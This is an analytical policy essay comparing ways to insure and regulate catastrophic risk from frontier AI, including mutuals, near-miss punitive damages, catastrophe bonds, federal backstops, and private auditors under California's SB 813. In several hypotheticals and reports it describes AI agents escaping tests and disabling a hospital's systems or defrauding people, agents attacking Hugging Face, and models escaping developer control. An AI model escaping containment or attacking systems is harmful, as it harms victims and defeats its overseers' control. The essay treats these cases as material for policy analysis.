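If nobody sells $2 billion policies, a law that requires them would halt frontier development. Trout doesn't want that, so he suggests that government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a compulsory pool if they don't. In a compulsory pool, regulators make insurance companies cover a risk jointly.

Suppose five developers form a mutual and one of them causes a $2 billion loss. If they share the cost equally, each pays $400 million. The other four therefore pay $1.6 billion for a loss they didn't cause, so all five have a strong reason to inspect each other beforehand. They would also share the benefit of safety research that none of them would fund alone. A mutual should charge less than a pool because it returns any surplus to its members, and it could borrow engineers from them, as the nuclear industry does. Trout ranks the pool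 second because he expects it to cost more and do less to prevent losses.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also favor a mutual. They think traditional insurers should contribute expertise but can't supply most of the money. The co-authors include Weil and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, AIUC, the broker Aon and the insurer QBE, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

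A mutual is owned by the companies it is supposed to restrain. All five might prefer weak conditions if strict ones would delay every release, especially since the mutual would pay for so little of the worst disasters. In nuclear power, a federal regulator could act against a plant regardless of what the other owners thought. Engineers borrowed from one company would also have to inspect a competitor's most valuable secrets. A pool of insurance companies avoids these conflicts, but its members wouldn't have chosen the business and would need to hire people who understood it.

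Trout would also change liability law to make this cover easier to provide. Trout's 2024 paper proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so companies that use its model wouldn't need to insure against the same event. The law would cap liability well above what developers could pay. Lawmakers would have to define these events, which Trout suggests they could do by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or who was harmed.

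### Weil's mandate for insurable harm

Weil would limit compulsory cover to harms that private capital can pay for. Policies would run for a year and cover a developer's whole business, so a routine model update wouldn't need a new policy. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model for download, or the discovery of capabilities beyond those already evaluated. Weil compares this to workers' compensation, where insurers base the premium on an estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year.

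This avoids asking insurers to promise money they don't have. But regulators would still have to set the amount of cover. Weil says in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they would need to estimate the maximum harm each system was likely to cause, and he expects that to require advances in the science of evaluating models.

Weil also wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. A false probability is harder to define than a false statement about a test result, because an insurer's estimate of a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster may have been reasonable even if one happens the next year. A court could still punish an insurer for hiding a failed test or for publishing a figure it didn't believe. Insurers might respond by putting less in writing, as investigators of data breaches do.

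The largest gap in this plan is that it leaves most of the harm from the worst catastrophes uninsured. If private insurers can cover $2 billion, compulsory insurance would cover 0.2% of the damage in a $1 trillion disaster. Weil leaves the rest to public oversight and other tools, so government would still need, for the worst risks, the expertise that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

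Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. He argues in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Courts can't collect enough after a catastrophe, so they would make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's billing system, which costs the hospital $5 million. Suppose one escape in 1,000 would turn into the $1 trillion disaster. The developer could pay only $50 billion after a disaster, which would leave $950 billion unpaid. The court therefore adds a thousandth of the unpaid amount, or $950 million, to the hospital's $5 million. If the developer has one escape a year on average, a precaution that halves the number of escapes saves it about $500 million a year. The precaution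 is worth the same amount to society, which is far more than the $100 million it costs.

The calculation works only if there are many near misses for each disaster. If there were only ten, a court would have to award about $95 billion in damages for each, bankrupting the developer over $5 million of actual harm. In this example the precaution would still pay for itself, because a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 billion is a large enough threat. But Weil says that with so few warnings, punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks, and that government might then have to approve models before release.

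A court would probably struggle to arrive at one in 1,000, because nobody has a record of escapes that became trillion-dollar disasters. If the hospital's expert said one in 100 and the developer's expert said one in 100,000, their figures for damages would be $9.5 billion and $9.5 million. Engineers could rebuild the test and rerun the escape, but 3,000 reruns without a disaster would show only that the chance was probably below one in 1,000. The reruns also couldn't include everything that might have happened once the agent reached a real power grid.

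The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 would raise the same problem. Hugging Face could ask OpenAI to pay for investigating the breach and repairing its systems. Under Weil's rule, a court would also have to decide what harm the agents might have done to a more vulnerable target and how likely it was. Weil's view that similar failures would lead to the worst disasters may justify treating the breach as a near miss, but it isn't enough to calculate damages.

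American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and $950 million is 190 times the hospital's loss. The Court has let judges consider potential harm to the plaintiff, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be other people. Some states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so the risk of these awards wouldn't affect premiums there.

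Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disasters. Suppose a cheap alarm stops half of all escapes, but only clumsy ones that would never have become serious. The developer would save about $475 million a year in damages while the chance of a disaster stayed the same. Weil concedes this danger in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely a particular kind of small harm is tied to the large risk. A court could then award little for clumsy escapes, but judging that connection would require it to understand AI failures better than anyone does now.

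Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues instead recommend a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Such a system would be difficult to run if reporting a near miss could cost a company $950 million.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds cover disasters with money from investors, who have much more of it than insurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, proposes such bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would pay for the damage. The likely buyers are hedge funds and specialist funds that already buy bonds covering hurricanes and earthquakes.

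The bond's terms have to define the disaster that triggers payment. A court award would be an accurate trigger but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster but might happen without doing much harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set amount, which avoids arguments over who was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, where a technical event puts the money on hold and a court later confirms liability.

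Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The coupon would also reveal something about the risk, but less than it seems to. If investors demand 12%, they might expect to lose 2% a year and want an extra return of five times that, or expect to lose 4% a year and want an extra return of only twice that. Outsiders can't tell which. An AI disaster would also probably hurt technology stocks, so investors who own those stocks would want a higher coupon for the same risk. And a $500 million bond would lose everything in a $500 million accident, so its price wouldn't show how likely a $1 trillion accident was.

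Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or thought the developer knew something they didn't. Trout and colleagues raise this second problem and conclude that bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting. They add that the bonds are expensive because investors have to put up all the money in advance, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

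Reti and Weil would reward safer developers by adding a surcharge to the coupon based on an independent index of safety practices. This would give developers little financial reason to take expensive precautions. Even if the $100 million precaution halved the developer's $10 million annual payment, it would save only $5 million a year. Someone would also have to decide which practices the index counted as safe. If a law made the bonds compulsory, as Reti and Weil say it could, that person would in effect be writing a public standard.

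### Making developers pay for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state funds that use money from other insurers to pay a failed insurance company's customers. The Price-Anderson Act applies a similar principle to reactor owners, though it limits what each one pays.

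Suppose five developers could each pay $50 billion. After a $1 trillion disaster, victims could collect $250 billion instead of $50 billion. The $100 million precaution would save the developer that takes it only $25 million a year, as before, but it would also save each of the other four $25 million. Together they would save $125 million, so they would benefit from sharing the cost or putting pressure on the careless developer. This works only if they can find out what their rivals are doing and agree on how to respond. Friedman suggests exempting these safety agreements from antitrust law, which normally restricts cooperation between competitors.

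Friedman would divide the remainder among developers according to riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Because these mostly measure size, a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would owe the same amount, and the formula would discourage growth more than carelessness. A formula that measured care would have to solve the problem insurers have with P3.

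Sharing the cost also weakens the incentive for the developer responsible for the harm to prevent it, if the other developers start paying too early. The cleanest solution is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has first. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous one. He considers setting a fixed amount at which the others start to pay, or letting a public authority decide case by case, which would mean the authority chooses which AI companies survive.

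In my example, the disaster would bankrupt all five developers and still leave $750 billion unpaid. A government that depended on their models would face great pressure to rescue them, and developers who expected a rescue would have less reason to monitor each other. Capping each company's share would avoid this, but would also reduce the money available to victims and the incentive to prevent the disaster.

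### A federal backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after insurers had begun to exclude terrorism. The act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of losses above that, up to a total of $100 billion a year for the whole program.

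A similar backstop could make AI insurance much cheaper. In the earlier example of 10,000 businesses that used the same model, each paid $60,000 a year, mostly because the insurer had to keep $10 billion available for a fault that struck once a century. If the government covered about $8 billion of that loss for free, each business's premium could fall to about $12,000 a year.

The insurer would also have less reason to prevent the fault. Suppose it could halve the chance of a fault by spending $20 million a year on monitoring the model. This would save it $50 million a year in expected claims without the backstop but only about $10 million with it, so with the backstop it wouldn't pay for the monitoring. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

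They suggest that government ask for something in return, such as security requirements, more openness or a financial contribution. Government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce. That would help with P3, but insurers would then rely on the government to tell them which models were dangerous.

Government also has to decide which disasters qualify. The Treasury must certify that an attack was terrorism before the federal terrorism insurance program pays, and it never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. An AI program would need to settle whether a cyberattack qualifies if a person planned it but an AI model carried out most of it. Officials faced the same problem when they considered a backstop for cyber insurance. According to Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature*,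 Lloyd's of London wanted a narrow program, while a group representing corporate risk managers wanted one that covered every part of the economy. A federal agency would have defined the security practices that policyholders might have to follow, and security companies urged the government to require the kinds of products they sold.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes to fix the subsidy by charging developers a fee that reflects their risk. In the $1 trillion example, the fee would be $950 million a year, the expected damage beyond what the developer could pay. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $475 million. Trout prefers this to Weil's near-miss damages, provided the government can price the risk accurately, because there would be fewer lawsuits and developers would know more clearly which risks to reduce. He would return the money to the industry by matching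 companies' contributions to safety research.

This is the only proposal here that would charge the developer every year for the full risk of an uninsurable disaster. But the government would have to estimate a probability that insurers can't estimate. If its estimate were a tenth of the true figure, the precaution would cut the fee by only $47.5 million. Even with the $25 million the developer saves in expected damages, that isn't enough to cover the precaution's cost. A flat fee would be easier to set but would do nothing for safety. Trout cites the US oil spill fund, which is funded mostly by a fixed tax on each barrel, and says that such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

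Some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop for AI, the Hindustan Times reported in October 2026. The political mood in Washington is not very favorable. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to exempt AI companies from liability, arguing that nothing would do more for safety than holding them responsible for their products, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The government could provide a backstop without exempting anyone, by paying victims while leaving the developer liable up to the full value of its assets. A backstop with a low liability cap would be much closer to what Bessent opposes.

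Common Dreams reports in *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026) that House progressives have drafted a resolution against federal bailouts of AI companies. The resolution concerns a financial collapse rather than insurance claims, but its supporters would probably dislike free public reinsurance too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. That would strengthen P1, but it wouldn't ensure that developers had the money to pay. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* (2026), none of the competing proposals in Congress is likely to advance soon.

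### Whether these choices define acceptable risk

By comparison, a bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress specifies which risks are too great to allow. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

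An insurance law could use the same amounts and perils without forbidding anything. A developer with the required cover could still release a model that might do $1 billion of damage. Choosing amounts, perils and triggers therefore doesn't normally define acceptable risk, but it is still a decision about safety because it determines which harms developers must pay for and which the public will bear.

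Compulsory insurance restricts developers more when cover is scarce. If the minimum is $300 million, a developer can probably buy a policy. If it is $2 billion and nobody sells that much cover, frontier development becomes illegal until the government creates an insurance pool. The government must then decide whether the pool can turn a developer away. A pool that must accept everyone loses its strongest means of enforcing its conditions, while one that can refuse developers is effectively a licensing authority whose conditions are the safety standard.

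Near-miss damages and risk-based fees don't give anyone that power, since a developer may always pay and continue. They require a public estimate of how likely each developer is to cause a disaster, which is harder to provide. An agency that could make this estimate would have much of the knowledge it needed to set a limit on risk. It still wouldn't have to know which precautions were cheapest, so developers could choose their own, and this is the main part of the original argument that still holds for catastrophes.

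| Proposal | What government must decide | Whether government must estimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow mandate | Which developers must insure, for how much, against which perils and with which insurers | Roughly, to choose the amount and perils |
| Mutual or compulsory pool | Whether to force insurers to take part, whether the pool can refuse a developer, and what rivals may share | No, the mutual or pool does |
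| Weil's mandate | How much cover each level of capability needs, what makes a risk assessment false, and how to oversee uninsured risks | Yes, for the maximum harm and the uninsured risks |
| Near-miss damages | What counts as a near miss, and how large and how likely the disaster was | Yes, in every case |
| Compulsory catastrophe bonds | The minimum amount, acceptable triggers and who keeps the safety index | Roughly, to choose the amount |
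| Shared liability | Which companies belong, when the others start paying, how to divide the bill and whether to cap it | Roughly, to divide the bill |
| Federal backstop | Which events qualify, where public money starts and stops, what fee to charge and what conditions to impose | Yes, if the fee reflects risk |

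## Insurers, paid auditors or the state as authors of the standard

A law can set how much insurance a developer must carry without specifying what the developer must do to be safe. Someone still has to decide which tests a model must pass before release, how the developer must secure it, and which results should stop a launch. An insurer could write those rules into its policy as conditions of coverage. An auditor paid by developers could write them and certify those that comply, or a government agency could put them into regulations.

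| | Insurer | Hired auditor | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, in premiums | The developer, in fees | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| What it loses if it is wrong | Claims, up to the policy limit | Its reputation and perhaps its license | No money, though officials may lose their jobs |
| What it can see | What customers agree to show, and their claims | What its contract lets it inspect | What the law lets it demand from every developer, plus secret information |
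| Whom it answers to | Its owners | Its clients and whoever licenses it | Elected officials and courts |

Only the insurer loses money directly when it misjudges a risk, but the policy limit caps that loss at a small fraction of what a catastrophe would cost. A government agency can consider the full cost when it writes a rule, but it loses no money if the rule is wrong. A hired auditor has neither the insurer's direct financial stake nor the agency's ability to consider the full cost, yet several laws and bills from 2026 rely on auditors.

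### Private regulators with a public license

The fullest case for having paid private regulators write the standard is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It argues that governments are too slow to turn laws into technical requirements for AI, but that leaving the job to industry lets companies decide questions that belong to voters. In US accounting, for example, industry groups supplied an average of 60% to 65% of the responses to a private standard-setter's drafts.

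Under their plan, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve it. Developers must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulator sets the technical requirements, checks that its clients follow them, and can fine those that don't. The government monitors the results and can suspend or revoke a license. Since every licensed regulator must achieve the required outcome, they should compete on cost rather than leniency.

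This could work well for driverless cars, because an agency can count crashes without understanding the software, but it is harder for catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark sketch a license for firms that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests would have to give "high confidence" that even state-of-the-art attacks on the model wouldn't give such a person much help. A government-appointed group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and which attacks are state of the art. The private firms would build the tests, but the experts would make the hardest judgments in the standard.

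Hadfield and Clark expect government to find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an agency could supervise them directly. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market in regulators. Their plan therefore seems better suited to the many businesses that use AI than to the few that build frontier models.

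One advantage of a private regulator over a national agency is that several countries could license it, each with its own required outcomes. A developer could then enter all of those markets through one regulator, without the countries first having to agree on a common standard.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification. A developer that met a licensed private body's standards and passed its yearly audit would receive a safe harbor from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. Developers would also remain liable for their own use of a model, for instance if it escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. Dean Ball is a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that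 has turned his approach into model legislation.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. When a swindler phones thousands of people, his victims can't sue the phone company. Ball argues that intelligence underlies everything people do, so a developer liable for every foreseeable misuse would be liable for almost anything. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business used Manus to hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

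The comparison with the telephone is weaker for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because such a developer can watch for misuse and refuse requests. Ball's complaint about the cost of lawsuits is more persuasive. He says that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays people who can't easily sue, and Ball doesn't propose a similar fund alongside his safe harbor, so victims of misuse would have to recover their losses from the criminal.

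The safe harbor also leaves the private body's standard to provide all the incentive for care that liability provided. Suppose the $1 billion accident from the earlier example is a customer's misuse of a model. Without certification, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend $4 million a year on precautions and expect $10 million a year in damages, or $14 million in total. With certification, it pays only for what the private body requires. If the body requires the $4 million precaution, the developer is as careful as it would be under strict liability. If the body requires only $1 million of paperwork that prevents no accidents, the developer does only the paperwork, and the yearly chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2%.

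If only one private body set the standard, it would have a lot of power, since the developer would accept any standard that cost less than $14 million a year. Competition removes that power, because the developer can save $3 million a year by choosing a body that requires only the paperwork over one that requires the $4 million precaution.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Weil's main objection to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI developers, is that developers would shop for lenient ones. Companies that issued bonds did this before the 2008 financial crisis. They chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies competed by being lenient. Weil adds that a liability shield replaces the incentive to reduce risk by any worthwhile means with a narrower incentive to do whatever earns the shield.

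Proponents reply that government can revoke the license of a lax IVO. Ball would extend this threat to the IVO's clients. If Companies A and B used the same IVO, and B's model caused a major harm after poor oversight, the IVO could lose its license and both companies would then lose their protection. Both therefore have a reason to avoid an IVO with a reputation for leniency.

The strength of that reason depends on how likely revocation is and how much it would cost the developer. If revocation leaves each client without protection for a year, during which it faces the full $14 million, the lenient IVO is still cheaper unless the yearly chance of revocation is above about 23%. The threat would be much stronger if revocation also let victims sue over accidents that had already happened, because the developer would then expect to pay $20 million a year for its lack of care. A government might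 also hesitate to revoke the license of an IVO that had certified every leading developer, since all of them would lose their protection at once.

Weil replies that a public body able to catch lenient IVOs would need the expertise and independence that government supposedly lacks. If it had both, there would be much less reason to hire IVOs. This argument goes too far for harms an agency can count, such as car crashes. Hadfield and Clark also point out that rival IVOs would have a reason to report one another for cheating. For catastrophes, though, Weil seems to be right, because the agency would have to judge an IVO's methods before anything had gone wrong.

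Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning, but they blame the lack of oversight. The agencies had no formal government supervisor, and the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes. Since issuers also chose and paid the agencies, we can't tell from the financial crisis which of these faults mattered most.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed payment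 and checking together, so it doesn't settle the argument about the rating agencies either. But it suggests a simple fix for AI audits, which is to fund them through a levy on developers and let the state choose the auditor. The state could choose auditors at random without any knowledge of AI, but it would need that knowledge to recheck their work.

Developers choose and pay their insurers, just as they do their auditors, so insurance doesn't remove the conflict of interest. But a lenient insurer loses money on common accidents, so it has a reason to find problems before it sells a policy. It could hire the same auditors itself, and they would then work for the insurer instead of the developer.

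An auditor may depend on a developer even when it charges no fee. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofit METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. OpenAI could have made the work much harder by refusing access, though this doesn't mean that METR went easy on the company.

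### Underwriters Laboratories and fire codes

Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because electricity was new and dangerous, and they had to pay when badly made equipment burned down a building. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to these insurers, so its early history supports relying on insurers rather than hired auditors.

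Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, which looks like the conflict of interest that made credit ratings unreliable. Weil explains that the arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people whose kitchen it might burn. They want a mark they can trust, so manufacturers want one too. An AI company's customers have less reason to care whether a mark can be trusted if the likely victims are strangers. A business that buys an AI agent to pay its invoices will want evidence that the agent has passed a serious test, which a certificate such as AIUC-1 could provide, but it loses nothing if the underlying model helps someone attack a hospital in another country.

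UL's mark matters to regulators as well as buyers. The federal workplace safety agency requires employers to use certified versions of many kinds of electrical equipment, and it decides which laboratories, including UL, may certify them. This system is close to the market Hadfield and Clark describe, with competing private testers, fees from manufacturers and a public license, and it has lasted for decades. But electrical faults are common and leave evidence, so a laboratory that passed bad products would soon have a record of fires, whereas an IVO that passed a dangerous frontier model might have no record of failure until the model caused a catastrophe.

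Fire codes show how private rules can become law. The National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896, and the International Code Council write most American fire and building codes, according to CSIS. Their model codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, which almost all do. Adoption extends the rules to owners without insurance, and elected officials can reject or amend them first.

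That last step matters because a safety standard usually contains choices that aren't technical. Hadfield and Clark cite an international standard on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures of unfairness. Engineers can calculate each measure, but elsewhere in the economy courts and legislatures decide which one counts as discrimination. Similarly, a tester can estimate how much a model would help a biologist and how much it would help a terrorist, but its expertise doesn't qualify it to decide how to weigh one against the other.

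The people who wrote fire codes also had evidence to work from, because buildings burned often and anyone could test how brick and wooden walls held up in a fire. CSIS remarks that nobody would sell fire insurance without knowing which materials burn. For AI agents that make ordinary mistakes, insurers could try out different policy conditions and legislators could then adopt the ones that reduced claims, but nobody can run such a trial for catastrophes.

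### What an audit does to a lawsuit

California has come closest to putting Ball's exchange into law, with a bill called SB 813 that was later weakened. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

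Even a presumption could have weakened the incentive to take care. In the $1 billion example, the developer buys the $4 million precaution only if it expects to pay at least $400 million for an accident. Suppose victims would win 80% of cases without the presumption and 30% with it. The developer's expected payment per accident would fall from $800 million to $300 million, and it would not buy the precaution unless the certifier required it.

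Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026, though Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit done to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A court can take the audit into account, much as it considers industry custom in a negligence case, but the victim starts with no extra burden. Developers stay liable, so their insurers still have a reason to care what the audit finds.

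Audits under SB 813 are voluntary, and the state doesn't endorse any model that passes. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it examines, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even so, the IVO knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed the bill as premature and said it did too little to ensure that IVOs would be competent.

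The law also leaves open who writes the standard. An IVO proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for approval. The state agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. In the final text, an audit instead concerns the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's main frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, so an audit could amount to checking that a developer follows its own framework.

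A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits in California. Mondaq reports that auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. Auditors must list deficiencies and how to fix them in their reports, and must keep the records for at least ten years. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry shouldn't "simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

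An audit produces a written list of deficiencies, which companies' lawyers tried to avoid after data breaches. If an accident followed, victims would want to see what the auditor had found and what the developer had left unfixed. A careful developer may welcome an audit because it could help in court, but a careless one has good reason not to order an audit, and the law doesn't require one.

On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027, well before the deadline in the law. He also asked for recommendations on stationing IVOs inside frontier companies, having them verify developers' safety frameworks, and giving the government a way to confirm that a frontier model can be shut down.

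Weil reports that Connecticut's pilot program, enacted in spring 2026, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to examine how they manage risk and report to federal officials. This would prevent careless developers from avoiding audits, but developers would still typically choose and pay their IVOs.

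### Incident reports and public expertise

Some public rules would help insurers judge risk, most clearly mandatory incident reporting. Suppose careful developers have four containment failures a year on average and careless ones have eight. With five developers of each kind, a year of reports would show about 20 failures among the careful developers and 40 among the careless ones, a gap that chance would seldom produce. Insurers would need centuries of data on billion-dollar accidents to detect the same difference.

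Insurers would need to interpret incident reports carefully, because a developer that monitors its AI agents closely will notice more failures than one that hardly looks. An insurer that raised the premium after every report would penalize good monitoring. For the reports to be useful, small failures also have to be a reasonable guide to large ones. Even so, CSIS calls a federal database of AI incidents its cheapest recommendation and says the others depend on it.

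Schwarcz and Wolff argue that faith in insurers has delayed a reporting law before. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think reporting could have started twenty years earlier if officials hadn't assumed that companies, led by insurers, would collect the data themselves. CSIS gives nearly the opposite account of the same period, in which Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s but passed only narrow laws, so insurers were the only regulator that kept up. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have relied on insurers because Congress was deadlocked. But a reporting law doesn't limit what insurers can do, so there is little reason to wait to see whether they manage without one.

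Private oversight could also leave the state with fewer people who understand AI. Hadfield and Clark want engineers to leave AI companies for private regulators, because they doubt that government can build the necessary tools. Their plan still needs officials who can tell a good private regulator from a bad one, and those officials would come from the same small group of specialists. They acknowledge the danger, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing, and government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

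### Rules for harm that nobody can undo

Governments can write technical rules quickly. After China issued regulations for generative AI in 2023, its national standards body turned them into numerical tests. Developers must assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A rule like this is easy to check, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker. If a model fails to refuse 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

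Public rules can be justified even if officials know no more than insurers or auditors, because the case for them depends more on timing. Courts award damages after an accident, insurers learn from claims, and a government may not discover that an IVO is lax until something goes wrong. Responding afterwards is acceptable when a developer can fix the fault and compensate the victims, but not when the harm is irreversible, as with a release that lets someone start a pandemic. A developer also can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download, even if it later discovers that the model is dangerous.

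Suppose a developer plans to publish such a model, and a three-month government test would cost the developer and its customers $200 million in delay. If the release has a 0.1% chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, and the test would halve that chance, the test prevents $500 million of expected harm. If the chance is only 0.01%, the test prevents $50 million and isn't worth the delay. An official who thought the two figures equally likely should still require the test, because its average benefit is $275 million. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would save at most $1 million in expected claims, so it would have little reason to insist on the test, and an auditor paid by the developer would have even less.

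The agency might still be too lenient, because companies complain about delays at once and nobody notices a disaster that didn't happen. Ball worries instead that a regulator will keep adding requirements while China catches up, and he would not give his licensing commission broad power to make rules. A legislature could partly address that concern by requiring public approval only for a short list of decisions that a developer can't reverse. Routine updates wouldn't need approval, since a developer can withdraw a faulty update and pay whoever it hurt.
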